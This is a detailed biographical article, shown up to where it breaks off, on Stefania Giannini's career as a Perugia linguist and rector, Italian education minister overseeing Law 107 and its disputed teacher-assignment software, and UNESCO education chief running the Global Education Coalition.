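# Stefania Giannini: linguist, Italian education minister and head of education at UNESCO

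## Linguist and rector in Perugia, to 2013

Stefania Giannini (born in Lucca, Tuscany, on 18 November 1960) is an Italian linguist. She taught at the University for Foreigners of Perugia from 1991 and was its rector, the elected head of the university, from October 2004 to March 2013. She sat in the Italian Senate from 2013 to 2018 and was Minister of Education, University and Research from February 2014 to December 2016. In May 2018 she became Assistant Director-General for Education at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, running its education work under the Director-General. She left in spring 2026. She is now President for Government Relations and Research at the education company Efekta, according to the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Stefania Giannini*. Many online biographies still give the UNESCO post as current. eLearning Africa's *Stefania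 Giannini*, a speaker's page for a June 2026 conference in Accra, has UNESCO under her name and the Efekta job in the text below it.

Giannini took her degree at the University of Pisa and a doctorate in linguistics at the University of Pavia. Her field was glottologia, an Italian academic term with no everyday English equivalent. *La glottologa Stefania Giannini, un'altra rettrice è il nuovo ministro dell'Istruzione*, a Corriere della Sera profile from the day of her appointment as minister, explains it as the historical study of languages, covering their families, the origins of their words, and how they relate and develop. In Italian universities the term also covers general linguistics, and Giannini's teaching ranged well beyond etymology.

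She became associate professor of glottologia and linguistics in 1991, according to the news site Blitz Quotidiano. She held the chair of phonetics and phonology, the study of speech sounds and how languages use them to tell words apart, from 1992 to 1994. She then held the chair of sociolinguistics, the study of how speech varies with social group and situation, until 1998. She became a full professor in 1999 and headed the department of language sciences from 2000 to 2004. Corriere della Sera reports that she held a chair of general linguistics at "the University of Perugia" from 1999. The city has two universities, so this may be a second post at the larger one or only a journalist's shorthand.

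### Three books

Giannini wrote *Fra grammatica e pragmatica* (1989), a book about double consonants in Latin, with Giovanna Marotta, though some lists of Giannini's works credit it to her alone. Marotta has been a full professor of linguistics at Pisa since 2001, according to the Università di Pisa's *Giovanna Marotta*.

In Latin, holding a consonant for longer could change the word: *ager* means "field" and *agger* "rampart", while *erat* means "was" and *errat* "wanders". *La geminatio consonantium*, a later article by the linguist Lucia Tamponi (2022), includes these pairs and traces how the Romans came to write the difference. Among inscriptions from Rome and Italy, Tamponi found 42 places in texts of the third century BC where classical spelling would have a double letter, but only 7 of them had one. Between 100 BC and AD 50, 362 out of 388 did. The long sounds were therefore older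 than the habit of writing them, so the earliest texts alone cannot show where they came from.

Some Latin double consonants clearly come from the way words were formed. *Accumulo*, "I heap up", is *ad* plus *cumulo*, with the *d* changed to a second *c*. Others are inside the root of a word, where no prefix or ending explains them. Giannini and Marotta called the first kind morphological and the second lexical, and they surveyed the competing theories about what had caused the lexical kind. Thirty-three years later, Tamponi still cited the distinction and referred readers to the book for the survey. This is modest evidence of how specialists received the book, but it suggests that no later work had made the survey redundant. The factors behind single and double spellings also remain a matter of debate, according to Tamponi (2025) in *Some evidence on geminatio consonantium between standardisation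 and variation*.

*Percorsi metalinguistici* (1996) is about the much later Latin of seventh-century Spain. It examines the theory of grammar in a textbook attributed to Julian, bishop of Toledo from 680 to 690. The historian of linguistics Anne Grondeux, reviewing the newest edition in *Iulianus Toletanus. Opera III* (2025), calls the textbook the last major grammar produced in Visigothic Spain. It came out of a classroom, and its editor Carracedo-Fraga, in *La doble redacción en el Ars grammatica de Julián de Toledo* (2021), describes teaching that runs by question and answer, follows the Roman grammarian Donatus, and uses examples the pupils would have known, among them Toledo, Zaragoza and two reigning kings.

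"Metalinguistic" means using language to talk about language, and a short passage shows the difficulty. The teacher asks how many parts the art of grammar has. The reply is that there are two, and that the first is written *per metaphoram et antiphoram*, "that is, by question and answer". This makes no sense as it stands, since metaphor has nothing to do with asking questions. Grondeux argues that the author was dealing with *hypophora* and *anthypophora*, the rhetorical terms for an opponent's point and the reply to it, and that the terms became garbled. A scholar who wants to understand Julian's theory of grammar therefore first has to decide what the text said.

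It is also unclear whose theory this is. The textbook survives in two versions, both apparently from the same school, and Carracedo-Fraga notes that scholars have argued for and against Julian's authorship since the edition of 1797. Giannini was also working before the whole text had been edited together. The 1973 edition left out one of its five sections, which Luigi Munzi published separately in 1980–81, and the first complete edition came only in 2025. Grondeux's review of that edition does not mention Giannini's book, though the review is mostly about manuscripts and contains little on grammatical theory.

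With *La fonologia dell'interlingua* (2003), Giannini turned to living speakers. An interlanguage is a learner's version of a foreign language at a given stage. It differs from both the mother tongue and the target language and has its own regularities. Consonant length is again a good example. Italian distinguishes *pala* (shovel) from *palla* (ball) by the length of the *l*. English does not distinguish words in this way, so English speakers have to learn to do it. A later study, *L'acquisizione del tratto di lunghezza consonantica in apprendenti l'italiano L2*, looked at how learners of Italian manage this. It came from a national research project of 2005–2007, in which Marotta led the Pisa unit. The study is not Giannini's work, but it deals with the kind of problem that a phonology of interlanguage has to solve. The problem was also a practical one at her university, which taught Italian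 to foreigners.

Giannini also wrote on comparative advertising in Europe (1999) and on language change (2003). All five of these books came out before she became rector.

### The University for Foreigners

The University for Foreigners of Perugia dates from 1925. Under its statute, it teaches and does research to spread knowledge of Italian language, culture and civilisation, and to promote dialogue and cooperation between countries. It belongs to the national university system, under special rules, and it awards ordinary Italian degrees and runs language courses for foreign students. It has a centre that certifies knowledge of Italian and another that studies water resources.

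The Università per Stranieri di Perugia is small. At the end of 2013 it had 63 academics, only ten of them full professors, according to its official report for that year, *Relazione sull'attività di formazione, ricerca e trasferimento tecnologico*. It also employed 25 teachers of Italian language and culture, 75 language assistants on permanent or temporary contracts, and 159 technical and administrative staff. Its degree courses had 1,191 students.

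An Italian rector is elected within the university. At Perugia the electoral college for the 2013 contest included five representatives of the language teachers, seven of the technical and administrative staff (two of them chosen by the language assistants) and two students, and the term was three years. In 2018 the college had 77 members, and the winner took 45 votes in a run-off, according to UmbriaOn's *Perugia Grego Bolli rettore alla Stranieri*. The rector issues the university's statute and regulations by decree, and reports each year to the board of administration and the academic senate on teaching, research and outside funding.

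### Rector from October 2004

Giannini took over on 1 October 2004. From 2005 to 2009 she represented Italy on the European Commission's selection committee for Erasmus Mundus, the EU programme of joint degrees with universities outside Europe. Blitz Quotidiano reported that she also sat on a development-cooperation panel at the Italian foreign ministry and on a committee for scientific and cultural relations with France. In 2008 a Brazilian college gave her an honorary degree for her work on international cooperation programmes. The business forum ABLF credits her with coordinating projects between universities in Europe and elsewhere, but doesn't name any. She also sat on the board of the Italian rectors' conference.

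In her last academic year, 2012/13, the university offered two three-year degrees and four two-year master's degrees. Italian language and culture remained central to its purpose, but its courses went well beyond the teaching of Italian. One master's course trained people for international relations and development work, another for advertising, and a third for promoting Italian products and culture abroad. Of the 132 students on its courses who were entering an Italian university for the first time that year, 92 chose international and advertising communication and 40 chose Italian language and culture.

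The clearest administrative changes date from 2012. Parliament had passed a law on the organisation of universities at the end of 2010, and the university issued a new statute in April 2012 and new general regulations in September. A rector's decree of 17 October created a single Department of Human and Social Sciences from 1 November (Università per Stranieri di Perugia, 2013). It replaced the department of comparative cultures and the department of language sciences, which Giannini had headed before her election.

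The fullest account of the university's finances and staff relations comes from Giannini's successor, Paciullo (2013), who set out his programme as a candidate for rector that April in *Progetto di governo per il triennio 2013-2016*. He wrote that the university had grown in staff, courses, buildings, international contacts and income, and called it a "healthy segment" of a system under tightening cuts. He added that its finances had allowed it to plan its academic recruitment. But he warned that it risked having no money of its own left for basic research, and he wanted to restore a guaranteed share for every teacher and researcher.

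Paciullo wrote that the teachers of Italian were still waiting for a new university contract, that their pay was frozen at its 2010 level, and that they had trouble getting access to research funds. He said the university could no longer put off a local contract on working hours and pay for the language assistants, some of whom had insecure jobs. He added that management had at times treated these colleagues purely as the other side in union negotiations. He also promised to give the collective bodies more than an advisory role in governing the university.

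It is hard to judge how far this is a criticism of Giannini. Paciullo never attacks her, and he blames the research squeeze mainly on the state of the economy and on government decisions. He had run master's programmes at the university which, by his account, brought in about €3 million of external money, so he had reason to speak well of the recent past. He was also seeking the votes of the language staff, who had seats in the electoral college. But the complaints about contracts are specific, and an insider addressing colleagues who knew the facts would have gained little by inventing them. Giannini seems to have left the university in sound condition for its time, but with an unsolved labour problem among the people who did much of its language teaching.

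Her UNESCO-era biography describes her as "one of the first and youngest women" to hold a rectorship in Italy. The wording is nearly identical in ETF's *Stefania Giannini*, on a United Nations page and in the ABLF's version, so these repeat one claim rather than confirm it separately. None of them offers a ranking or a comparison. Giannini was 43 when she took office. Maria Chiara Carrozza, her predecessor as minister and a few years younger, had also been a rector by the time Giannini entered government. "One of the first" may well be right, but checking it would require a list of Italy's women rectors and their dates.

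Giannini's rectorship appears to have ended on 15 March 2013, the day her term as a senator began. In the Università per Stranieri di Perugia's *D.D. n. 1 del 22.03.2013* (2013), the dean of the full professors declared the post vacant from that date because of her seat in parliament. The same biographies end the rectorship in 2012, while Corriere della Sera and Blitz Quotidiano end it in April 2013, perhaps because the dean called a vote for 17 April to choose the staff and student members of the electoral college. By 6 May Paciullo was in office and paying his first official visit to the president of the province, who thanked Giannini for her work, according to the Provincia di Perugia's *Prosegue lo stretto rapporto tra le due istituzioni perugine* (2013).

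## Senator and education minister, 2013–2016

Giannini entered national politics with Scelta Civica (Civic Choice), the centrist party that Mario Monti, then prime minister, founded for the general election of February 2013. She won a Senate seat in Tuscany, which ended her rectorship. The party won about 8% of the lower-house vote and split before the end of the year. She became its secretary that November. She was still secretary on 22 February 2014, when Matteo Renzi of the centre-left Democratic Party formed a coalition government and made her Minister of Education, University and Research.

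Scelta Civica soon ceased to be a national force. At the European election of May 2014, its joint list with other liberals won 0.7% of the Italian vote. In February 2015 Giannini and several fellow senators joined the Democratic Party, the prime minister's party. She was still a newcomer there when her main bill went to parliament the following month.

The ministry had little money to spare. Blitz Quotidiano listed two disputes with teachers among the ministry's urgent problems, one over seniority pay and the other over renewing their national contract. Italy held the rotating presidency of the EU Council in the second half of 2014, and Giannini chaired the meetings of EU education ministers.

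### Where Law 107 came from

For years, Italian state schools had filled permanent vacancies with teachers on temporary contracts. Many qualified teachers were on provincial lists, the *graduatorie ad esaurimento*, waiting for permanent jobs. These lists were closed to new names and would disappear once everyone on them had a post. In September 2014 the government published a plan, "La Buona Scuola" (The Good School), in which it promised to hire nearly 150,000 teachers and from then on to recruit only by competitive examination.

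On 26 November 2014 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on *Mascolo*, a group of cases brought by temporary staff in Italian schools. EU law requires governments to prevent the abuse of successive fixed-term contracts. Italy allowed schools to keep renewing them until it held new recruitment competitions, but it set no date for these and had held none between 2000 and 2011. The staff also could not claim compensation. The court found this combination incompatible with EU law.

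The hiring plan predates the judgment by almost three months, so the judgment cannot have prompted it. But the cases had been pending since 2013, and the government could hardly have dropped the plan once the court had ruled. Two paragraphs of the final law, Parlamento italiano's *Legge 13 luglio 2015, n. 107* (2015), address the same problem. They limited temporary contracts on vacant posts to 36 months in total, starting in September 2016, and set aside €10 million a year for 2015 and 2016 to pay court-awarded damages. Parliament repealed the 36-month limit in 2018.

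The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies on 27 March 2015. The Camera dei deputati's *Riforma del sistema nazionale di istruzione e formazione* (2015) lists Giannini on its title page as the minister presenting it, jointly with the ministers for public administration and the economy. But Renzi had launched the plan himself, and that May he defended the bill in a video, standing at a blackboard. Parliament then reworked the text. According to a Camera dei deputati briefing, the original 24 articles became 26 in the Chamber and then a single article of 212 paragraphs in the Senate, which finished with it on 25 June. The government had made the Senate vote a matter of confidence, so it would have had to resign if it lost. Politically, this was Renzi's reform. Giannini sponsored it in parliament and then had to run it. It is harder to say who wrote the individual provisions.

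### What the law changed, and what lasted

The most disputed change gave head teachers a say in which teachers joined their schools. The law divided each province into areas and assigned newly hired and transferred teachers to an area instead of a school. From 2016/17, heads would offer these teachers three-year posts based on their CVs and, if the head wished, an interview. Heads had to publish their criteria and declare that they were not closely related to the teacher. The regional school office placed any teachers left without a post. Teachers who already had a permanent post kept their school. An agreement with the unions suspended the system in 2018, and the budget law for 2019 ended the assignment of teachers to areas.

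Heads also gained control of a merit bonus for teachers, funded with €200 million a year from 2016. In each school, a committee of the head, three teachers, two representatives of parents or students and an outside member set the criteria, and the head decided who received money. *The implementation of merit pay for schoolteachers in Italian schools, 2015-2016*, an academic study of the first year, found that 82% of schools set up the committee and paid out the bonus, on average to one teacher in three. The budget law for 2020 ended heads' control of the money and left its use to bargaining with the unions, for the benefit of all school staff.

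The training card has lasted better. It gave every permanent teacher €500 a year for books, computers, courses, museums or the theatre, and the law budgeted €381 million for it, enough for about 762,000 people. Temporary teachers did not get the card. The EU court objected in 2022, and in 2023 parliament extended it to some of those on full-year contracts.

Work placements became compulsory in the last three years of upper secondary school, with a minimum of 400 hours at technical and vocational schools and 200 at the more academic *licei*. The law provided €100 million a year for them. *The Good school and subsequent reforms*, by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes easing the move from school to work as the reform's main objective, though the law opens with much broader aims, including reducing inequality and early school leaving. The budget law for 2019 kept the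 placements but cut the minimum to 210 hours in vocational schools, 150 in technical schools and 90 in the *licei*.

The law also required a national plan for digital schools, covering pupils' digital skills, teacher training, internet connections and digital textbooks. It gave schools €90 million for digital work and local training workshops in 2015 and €30 million each year after that. In *Il 2015 del Miur in 20 "tweet"*, the ministry (MIUR) put the plan at €1 billion, with 8,000 staff to promote it in schools. Most of that money must therefore have come from sources other than this law.

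### The hiring of 2015

The government planned 102,734 permanent appointments for the 2015/16 school year. According to Blitz Quotidiano, 36,627 were ordinary replacements, 10,849 would fill other vacant posts, and 55,258 were for new posts to "strengthen" schools through extra teaching, projects and short-term cover. The first two figures add up to the 47,476 vacancies that MIUR (2015) recorded in its July hiring decree. The total was already about a third below the number promised in September 2014.

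Regional offices first hired the ordinary replacements under the old rules, and a first round of the special plan followed. Phase B then offered the remaining vacancies nationwide, and phase C did the same for the 55,258 new posts. In August Giannini reported that the regional offices had already hired 29,000 teachers and that 71,643 people had applied for the national phases. Blitz Quotidiano reported that she also said the online platform had "worked perfectly".

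By the ministry's count, schools made nearly 90,000 permanent appointments in 2015, about seven-eighths of the number planned. One reason for the shortfall was that the available teachers did not have the subjects schools needed. In Phase B, which was expected to fill about 16,000 posts, the ministry made only 8,776 offers. Blitz Quotidiano, quoting Corriere della Sera, reported that the remaining posts would go to temporary staff for the year, the practice the plan was supposed to end.

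The eligibility rules also did not fully fit the problem. The plan took people from the provincial waiting lists and the 2012 competition, regardless of how much they had taught recently. A qualified teacher who was on neither list, even one with years of temporary service, had to enter the next competition, which offered 63,712 posts in 2016 and gave extra points for such service. According to Blitz Quotidiano, Giannini said restarting competitions was "essential" to give applicants certainty about when selections would take place.

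The reform gave many people secure jobs but did not produce a reliable supply of teachers. In its yearly report on Italian education, the European Commission (2019) counted more than 150,000 teachers hired since 2015. It found that the hiring had little or no effect on the average age of the profession, and that secondary schools still lacked qualified candidates, especially in the sciences.

### The strike and the "deportation" dispute

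On 5 May 2015, while the bill was in the Chamber, the main school unions went on strike together. They objected to heads choosing staff and awarding bonuses, and to the exclusion of many temporary teachers from the hiring plan. The national contract had also not yet been renewed. In the final debate in July, a supporter of the bill replied that it took account of the protests, and pointed to €1 billion of new money that year and €3 billion the next (Camera dei deputati, 2015). According to the schools magazine Tuttoscuola (2016), school staff received the law coolly and the unions announced a general mobilisation against it.

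That summer, applicants for the national phases had to rank every province in Italy, and anyone who refused an offer lost their place on the waiting lists and could not take part in later phases. Most vacancies were in the north and many applicants were in the south, and protesters spoke of "deportation". Bollettino ADAPT, a labour-law bulletin, described letters from teachers over 40, often with families, who had to choose between leaving home and unemployment. Davide Faraone, the junior education minister, answered on social media that this was "the biggest hiring of all time".

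In phase B teachers accepted 8,532 of the 8,776 offers, turned down 52 and left 192 unanswered. At least 7,000 of them would have to move to another city. Giannini said that she was satisfied, and Faraone took the result as proof that teachers recognised an opportunity. But the 97% acceptance rate is weak evidence that teachers were content, given the consequences of refusing. The government could fairly point out that moving north for work was not new. Blitz Quotidiano noted that some 7,700 teachers had asked to switch from southern to northern lists the year before, though they had done so by choice.

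### How software assigned the new teachers in 2015

The ministry used software to match applicants to posts in phases B and C. Each applicant's record contained their list entries, with a score for each subject they were qualified to teach, and their ranking of the provinces. Those qualified to support disabled pupils also said whether they preferred a support post or an ordinary one. The law required the program to process people from the 2012 competition first, then those on the waiting lists, by score. For each entry, it went down the applicant's ranking of provinces until it found a free post.

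The program gave province priority over subject. According to MIUR's guidance to applicants (2015), if a teacher had 100 points in one subject and 90 in another, the program tried the first province on their list for the 100-point subject, then the same province for the 90-point subject, and only then moved to the next province. Each teacher received a single offer of a permanent job in a given province and type of post, or no offer if nothing was free anywhere. Teachers had ten days to accept an offer. Renzi's wife, a teacher of literature and Latin, was among those waiting for a result in November, according to Blitz Quotidiano.

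A group of upper secondary teachers from Bari took the ministry to court over the results. In phase B they had received posts in distant provinces, in lower secondary schools and in subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, in phase C, colleagues with lower scores got posts in their own subject near home. The Bari teachers said that nobody had told them how the algorithm worked and that no official had looked at their cases.

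The order of the phases could have produced this result even if the code had no errors. Suppose a teacher in Bari has 100 points and a colleague in the same subject has 80. In phase B there is no vacancy in Bari, so the first teacher is offered a post in Milan and must accept it or leave the lists. The remaining posts go to others, so the colleague gets no offer. Phase C then opens new posts in Bari, and the colleague takes one. The program may also have contained errors, but an outsider could not tell without knowing how it worked.

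The regional administrative court for Lazio dismissed the Bari teachers' case in December 2016. The teachers appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, which in August 2017 ordered the ministry to look again for suitable local posts. The ministry did so, and by 2018/19 the teachers were working in upper secondary schools. In April 2019 the Council of State made its final ruling, in the teachers' favour (Consiglio di Stato, 2019, judgment no. 2270).

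The judges wrote that public bodies should in principle be encouraged to automate large, standardised procedures that leave no room for discretion, because automation is faster and less open to negligence or bias. But they treated an algorithm as an administrative rule, written by people and subject to the same principles as any other. Citizens must be able to find out who made it, how they developed it, which data it uses and what priorities it applies. The technical formula must come with an explanation that translates it into a legal rule citizens and judges can understand, and a court must be able to review all of it, including whether the rule is reasonable.

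The ministry failed this test. The Consiglio di Stato found that it was impossible to understand how the program had assigned the posts, and that this alone was enough to invalidate the procedure. The judges also found the results illogical and apparently at odds with the law's instruction to follow each applicant's preferences. They could compare the outcomes of phases B and C because they treated the two as one procedure, with one application form and one start date.

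### The transfers of 2016

The following year the ministry ran the exceptional round of transfers that Law 107 had ordered for 2016/17, using different rules and software. Permanent teachers hired before the 2015 plan could apply to move anywhere in Italy, including to posts that the new recruits held provisionally. Recruits hired from the waiting lists in phases B and C then had to go through the national transfer round themselves. A teacher who had found a job close to home in November 2015 could therefore lose it the next summer.

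Many ended up far away, and some complained that posts were free in the provinces they had asked for. Giannini defended the operation in September 2016 as part of "a gigantic hiring movement" and said that "what could have been foreseen was foreseen", according to FIRSTonline.

The teachers' union Gilda asked to see the algorithm. On 15 September 2016 the ministry gave the union a memorandum that described three steps: preparing the input data, assigning areas and schools, and publishing the results. The union's lawyer objected that this was only a summary and left out some of the conditions in the transfer agreement, and said the union wanted the source code. The ministry refused, arguing that source code was not an administrative document and that software was protected as intellectual property.

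TAR Lazio (2017), the same regional court that had turned down the Bari teachers, ruled for the union on 22 March 2017. It reasoned that the program was in substance the procedure, because it alone determined where each teacher went. If the ministry had handled the transfers by hand, the people affected would have had a right to see the documents, and the court reasoned that using a computer could not leave them with fewer rights. The court also found it irrelevant that a private company had written the code, since the ministry had commissioned it and used it to run a public service.

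That company was HPE Services, which had won the contract by tender. This is the best evidence on who designed the 2016 software, and it does not suggest that Giannini did. She was, however, politically responsible for the ministry that ordered the program and for the ministry's refusal to release the code.

Engineers working for the union then examined the code. According to Molise Tabloid, they judged it confused, incomplete and redundant, and said that it mixed two programming languages, one of them very old, and handled the input data wrongly. The union commissioned the review and was a party to the dispute, so the findings call for some caution. Untidy code can still give correct results, but the alleged mishandling of input is more serious because it could have sent people to the wrong place.

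A case over the 2016 transfers also reached the Council of State. Teachers hired in phase C had complained that they were moved far away despite vacancies in their preferred provinces, and had won in the lower court. In December 2019 the Council of State repeated that people must be able to understand an automated decision (Consiglio di Stato, 2019, judgment no. 8472). It added that a human must be able to check and overrule the decision, and that the algorithm must not discriminate.

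### Her replacement

Renzi resigned after voters rejected his constitutional reform in the referendum of 4 December 2016. Law 107 had left eight areas of reform to government decrees due by mid-January 2017, and Giannini had not yet completed this second stage. One of the decrees was to change how secondary teachers trained and entered the profession. Parlamento italiano's *Riordino, adeguamento e semplificazione del sistema di formazione iniziale* (2017) shows that the next government approved a draft on 14 January and sent it to parliament two days later, the last day allowed. Under the draft, graduates would first sit a competitive exam and then train for three years on a paid contract. The budget law for 2019 cut the training to one year.

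Paolo Gentiloni's government took office on 12 December 2016 with almost the same ministers. Giannini was the only one to leave the government altogether. Her successor was Valeria Fedeli, a Democratic Party senator who had led the textile workers' federation of the CGIL, Italy's largest trade union confederation. The government seems to have given no official reason for the change. The most likely explanation is the long quarrel with teachers over Law 107, which would fit the choice of a former union leader, but this is an inference.

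## Running education at UNESCO, 2018–2026

Giannini kept her Senate seat after leaving the ministry. From 2017 she also advised Carlos Moedas, the European commissioner for research, science and innovation. On 29 March 2018 Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's Director-General since the previous November, announced Giannini's appointment as head of education, according to a copy of the announcement in Artron's *联合国教科文组织管理团队新任命* (2018). Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Director-General Names New Members to Senior Management Team* reported that the other three appointees were a Chinese deputy director-general, a Chilean for culture and a Tunisian for communication.

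She started in May, succeeding Qian Tang of China, who had held the post since 2010. Angelino Alfano, the Italian foreign minister and a former colleague in Renzi's cabinet, welcomed the choice in his ministry's *Stefania Giannini appointed Assistant Director General for Education at UNESCO*. He said it recognised her abilities and Italy's growing engagement in the organisation.

### The job and its limits

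The vacancy notice for her successor, UNESCO's *Assistant Director-General for Education (Re-advertisement)* (2026), describes the job as it stood at the end of her term. The holder sets the Education Sector's strategy, manages its programme, seeks partners and money from governments, development banks, companies and foundations, and speaks for UNESCO at international meetings. The starting salary was about $248,000 a year.

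The largest duty is to coordinate SDG 4, the education goal of the 17 Sustainable Development Goals UN members adopted in 2015. The goal is inclusive, good-quality education and lifelong learning for everyone by 2030. Governments gave UNESCO this coordinating role in the Education 2030 Framework for Action.

Consultants hired by UNESCO's internal oversight office reviewed the education sector during Giannini's second year. In *Evaluation of the Future of UNESCO’s Education Sector*, Davis, Coulon and colleagues (2019) counted about 400 staff across Paris, 53 field offices and specialised institutes. The sector's budget for 2018–19 was $412.7 million, about 35% of UNESCO's total. Only $92 million of this came from the regular budget, which member states fund through their dues. The rest came from voluntary contributions, many of them tied to particular projects. The sector had yet to find more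 than half of its funding when UNESCO set the budget, but had largely closed that gap by the time of the review.

UNESCO's education budget is small for a world body. In 2018 it was $139 million, against $1.19 billion at UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and $4.5 billion at the World Bank. UNESCO's finances improved when the United States rejoined in 2023. Its *Draft Programme and Budget for 2024-2025 (42 C/5)* (2023) implies about $680 million for education over two years, though this includes voluntary money that UNESCO still had to raise. In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave again. A budget presentation by IOC, UNESCO's oceanographic commission, gives a spending plan of $534.6 million for the whole organisation in 2026–27, compared with a proposed regular budget of $685.4 million for 2024–25.

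In 2019 the sector had seven education institutes, in Geneva (curriculum), Paris (planning), Hamburg (lifelong learning), Moscow (information technology), Caracas (higher education), Addis Ababa (teachers) and New Delhi (peace and sustainable development). The 2024–25 draft budget provided for an eighth, in Shanghai. By the end of 2019 Giannini was also responsible for the UNESCO Institute for Statistics, which compiles the figures used to judge progress on SDG 4.

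The post gave her no power over schools. Governments are responsible for meeting the goal, and UNESCO can advise them, publish data and bring them together. It can also draft treaties, but these bind only the countries that ratify them. In November 2019, UNESCO's members adopted a treaty on recognizing higher education qualifications across borders. Davis and colleagues had called its preparation a significant milestone, after a long period with few new UNESCO education treaties.

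Their review was otherwise fairly critical. UNESCO had played a leading part in shaping SDG 4, but most interviewees thought it had lost momentum once the goal was adopted and had to be carried out. Almost half of survey respondents rated coordination between headquarters, institutes and field offices as poor. A quarter of UNESCO's country-level education projects cost less than $50,000, and field staff complained about the time they spent raising money for small projects and reporting on them. The review covered the years from 2010, so most of this predates Giannini.

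Her sector accepted all six recommendations, including those for stronger leadership on SDG 4 and fewer small projects. It is hard to say how much things improved. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviewed UNESCO as a whole, still found uneven coordination between headquarters, field offices and institutes (JIU, 2026).

### The Global Education Coalition

By April 2020, COVID-19 had closed schools and universities to about 1.6 billion people, roughly 90% of the world's students. UNESCO had launched the Global Education Coalition on 26 March to help countries teach remotely. Early partners included the World Bank, UNICEF, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Zoom and Khan Academy, a non-profit provider of online lessons.

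The Coalition works mainly as a broker. A government writes to the Coalition's small secretariat at UNESCO headquarters, which looks for partners that can supply what the country needs. Most partners contribute equipment, software, training or staff time, and some give money. The secretariat has relied on borrowed staff, including three people from the consultancy KPMG in 2023.

According to UNESCO's *United for SDG 4* (2024), the Coalition had grown to 222 partners and was active in 112 countries. Of the partners, 66 were companies and 79 were charities or other civil society groups. By its 2026 meeting in Paris it had more than 240 members, as Digital Promise's *The “People” Side of Systems Change* (2026) reported. UNESCO also set targets for four programmes and published its counts against them:

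| Programme | Target | Count in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Job skills for young people | 10 million by 2029 | 858,898 |
| Digital skills and training for teachers | 1 million by 2025 | 794,580 |
| Extra learning materials for pupils | 1 million by 2025 | more than 1 million |
| Education for marginalised girls and young women | 5 million by 2025 | 2,459,192 |

UNESCO compiled these figures from its partners' reports. They count people who were trained, reached or offered materials, which can be very different things. In Ukraine, for example, 51,652 teachers had enrolled in a course on digital teaching and emotional support, but only about 20,000 certificates had been awarded. Some of the other teachers may have finished later, as the course had begun only in October 2023.

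Ukraine is also the best example of the Coalition delivering tangible help. Google, Microsoft and UNESCO raised $25 million in money and goods, which secured a matching $25 million from the Global Partnership for Education, an international fund. Teachers received 50,000 computers during the war. A government would have struggled to negotiate this help with each donor separately.

The Coalition's effect on pupils' learning is unknown. The headline counts include no test results and no comparison with similar pupils who did not get its help. The problem extends beyond education, since JIU found that UNESCO has no method for measuring the impact of partnerships that don't involve money.

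The World Bank's *Remote Learning During COVID-19* describes the early evidence on the effectiveness of remote learning as "mixed at best". UNICEF estimated that at least 463 million children had no access to remote learning when their schools closed, according to UN News' *Globally, 1 in 3 children missed out on remote learning*. The Coalition set out to offer low-tech help as well as online lessons, but it mostly brokered digital services, which could do little for children without electricity or a device.

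### Technology companies in public schooling

Criticism of the Coalition began within days of its launch. Solidarité Laïque's *Beware* (2020), a statement by a French education charity, asked how a global coalition for education could do without teachers and learners. The charity accepted that companies could help in an emergency, but feared they would use the crisis to win customers and turn schooling into a market.

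Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, developed the argument in a blog post republished as NEPC's *New Pandemic Edtech Power Networks*. He called UNESCO's intentions "clearly admirable and necessary", but he worried that schools would adopt free tools in a hurry, build their teaching around them and then find it hard to give them up after the emergency. Public education would come to depend on private systems, and the companies would gain data on pupils and more influence over policy.

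One of Williamson's examples involved UNESCO directly. Its Moscow institute was Google's partner in Teach from Home, a website that offered teachers advice and tools during the closures. The tools were Google's standard school applications, which required a Google school account, and the site invited schools without one to sign up.

Williamson and Hogan (2020) extended this case in *Commercialisation and privatisation in/of education in the context of Covid-19*, a study for Education International, the world federation of teachers' unions. They argued that the Coalition lent credibility to technology companies. They also pointed out that its aims went beyond the emergency, since UNESCO wanted investment in remote learning to help build "more open and flexible education systems for the future".

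The closest thing to a reply from UNESCO is a legal notice, quoted by Williamson and Hogan, that it "does not endorse any product, service, brand or company". UNESCO said much the same about its online list of learning tools, but added that the tools tended to have many users and "evidence of impact". A school looking for help could easily have read that as a recommendation. The disclaimer also doesn't answer the main objection, because a school can become dependent on a product whether or not UNESCO endorses it.

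The critics' prediction about the Coalition's own effect is less well supported. Google and Microsoft gained huge numbers of school users in 2020, but schools everywhere needed software at once, and many would have chosen these companies anyway. No study seems to have separated the Coalition's influence from that sudden demand. The complaint about who runs the Coalition has better support. In 2024 UNESCO was planning a "more open and transparent Coalition" with more representative governance, which suggests that it also saw a need for change.

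### *An Ed-Tech Tragedy?*

In September 2023 UNESCO published a study by Mark West, one of its education specialists, of what happened when schooling moved to screens, televisions and radios. The later commercial edition, *An Ed-Tech Tragedy?* (2025), is 660 pages long.

"Technology-first solutions left a global majority of learners behind," the study found, as quoted in Axios' *UN* (2023). According to The San Juan Daily Star's *Dependence on tech caused staggering education inequality, UN agency says*, the study attributed this partly to years of exaggerated claims that digital tools would modernise and democratise learning. These claims had made online lessons look like the obvious answer, even where fairer, low-tech options were available. The study also found that the shift to online learning had favoured forms of learning that put "machines and profit before people", as quoted in Teacher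 Task Force's *An ed-tech tragedy?*. It called for putting the interests of pupils and teachers first and giving teachers more say in how they use technology.

Much of this resembles what Williamson and the unions had said in 2020, and UNESCO deserves some credit for publishing it, since it had founded the Coalition. The study covers the worldwide move to remote learning, most of which governments and schools arranged without UNESCO. It doesn't evaluate the Coalition itself, and it can't show how pupils would have fared without the Coalition.

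The study also didn't end UNESCO's work with technology companies. In its 2024 report, the Coalition celebrated new members from the industry and a partnership with the European EdTech Alliance, which would bring in smaller companies. The two positions are compatible if the companies serve plans made by governments and teachers, but critics doubted that they would. Critics still use the study. Ravitch (2026), in *UNESCO Report on the Dangers of Education Tech*, quoted its findings in May 2026 to argue that children need human teachers.

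### The 2022 summit and climate education

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened the Transforming Education Summit in New York in September 2022 to put education back on the political agenda after the pandemic. It followed a preparatory meeting at UNESCO in June. About 130 countries made national commitments on subjects such as lost learning, teachers, the cost of schooling and digital education. The commitments were voluntary, and governments faced no penalty for ignoring them.

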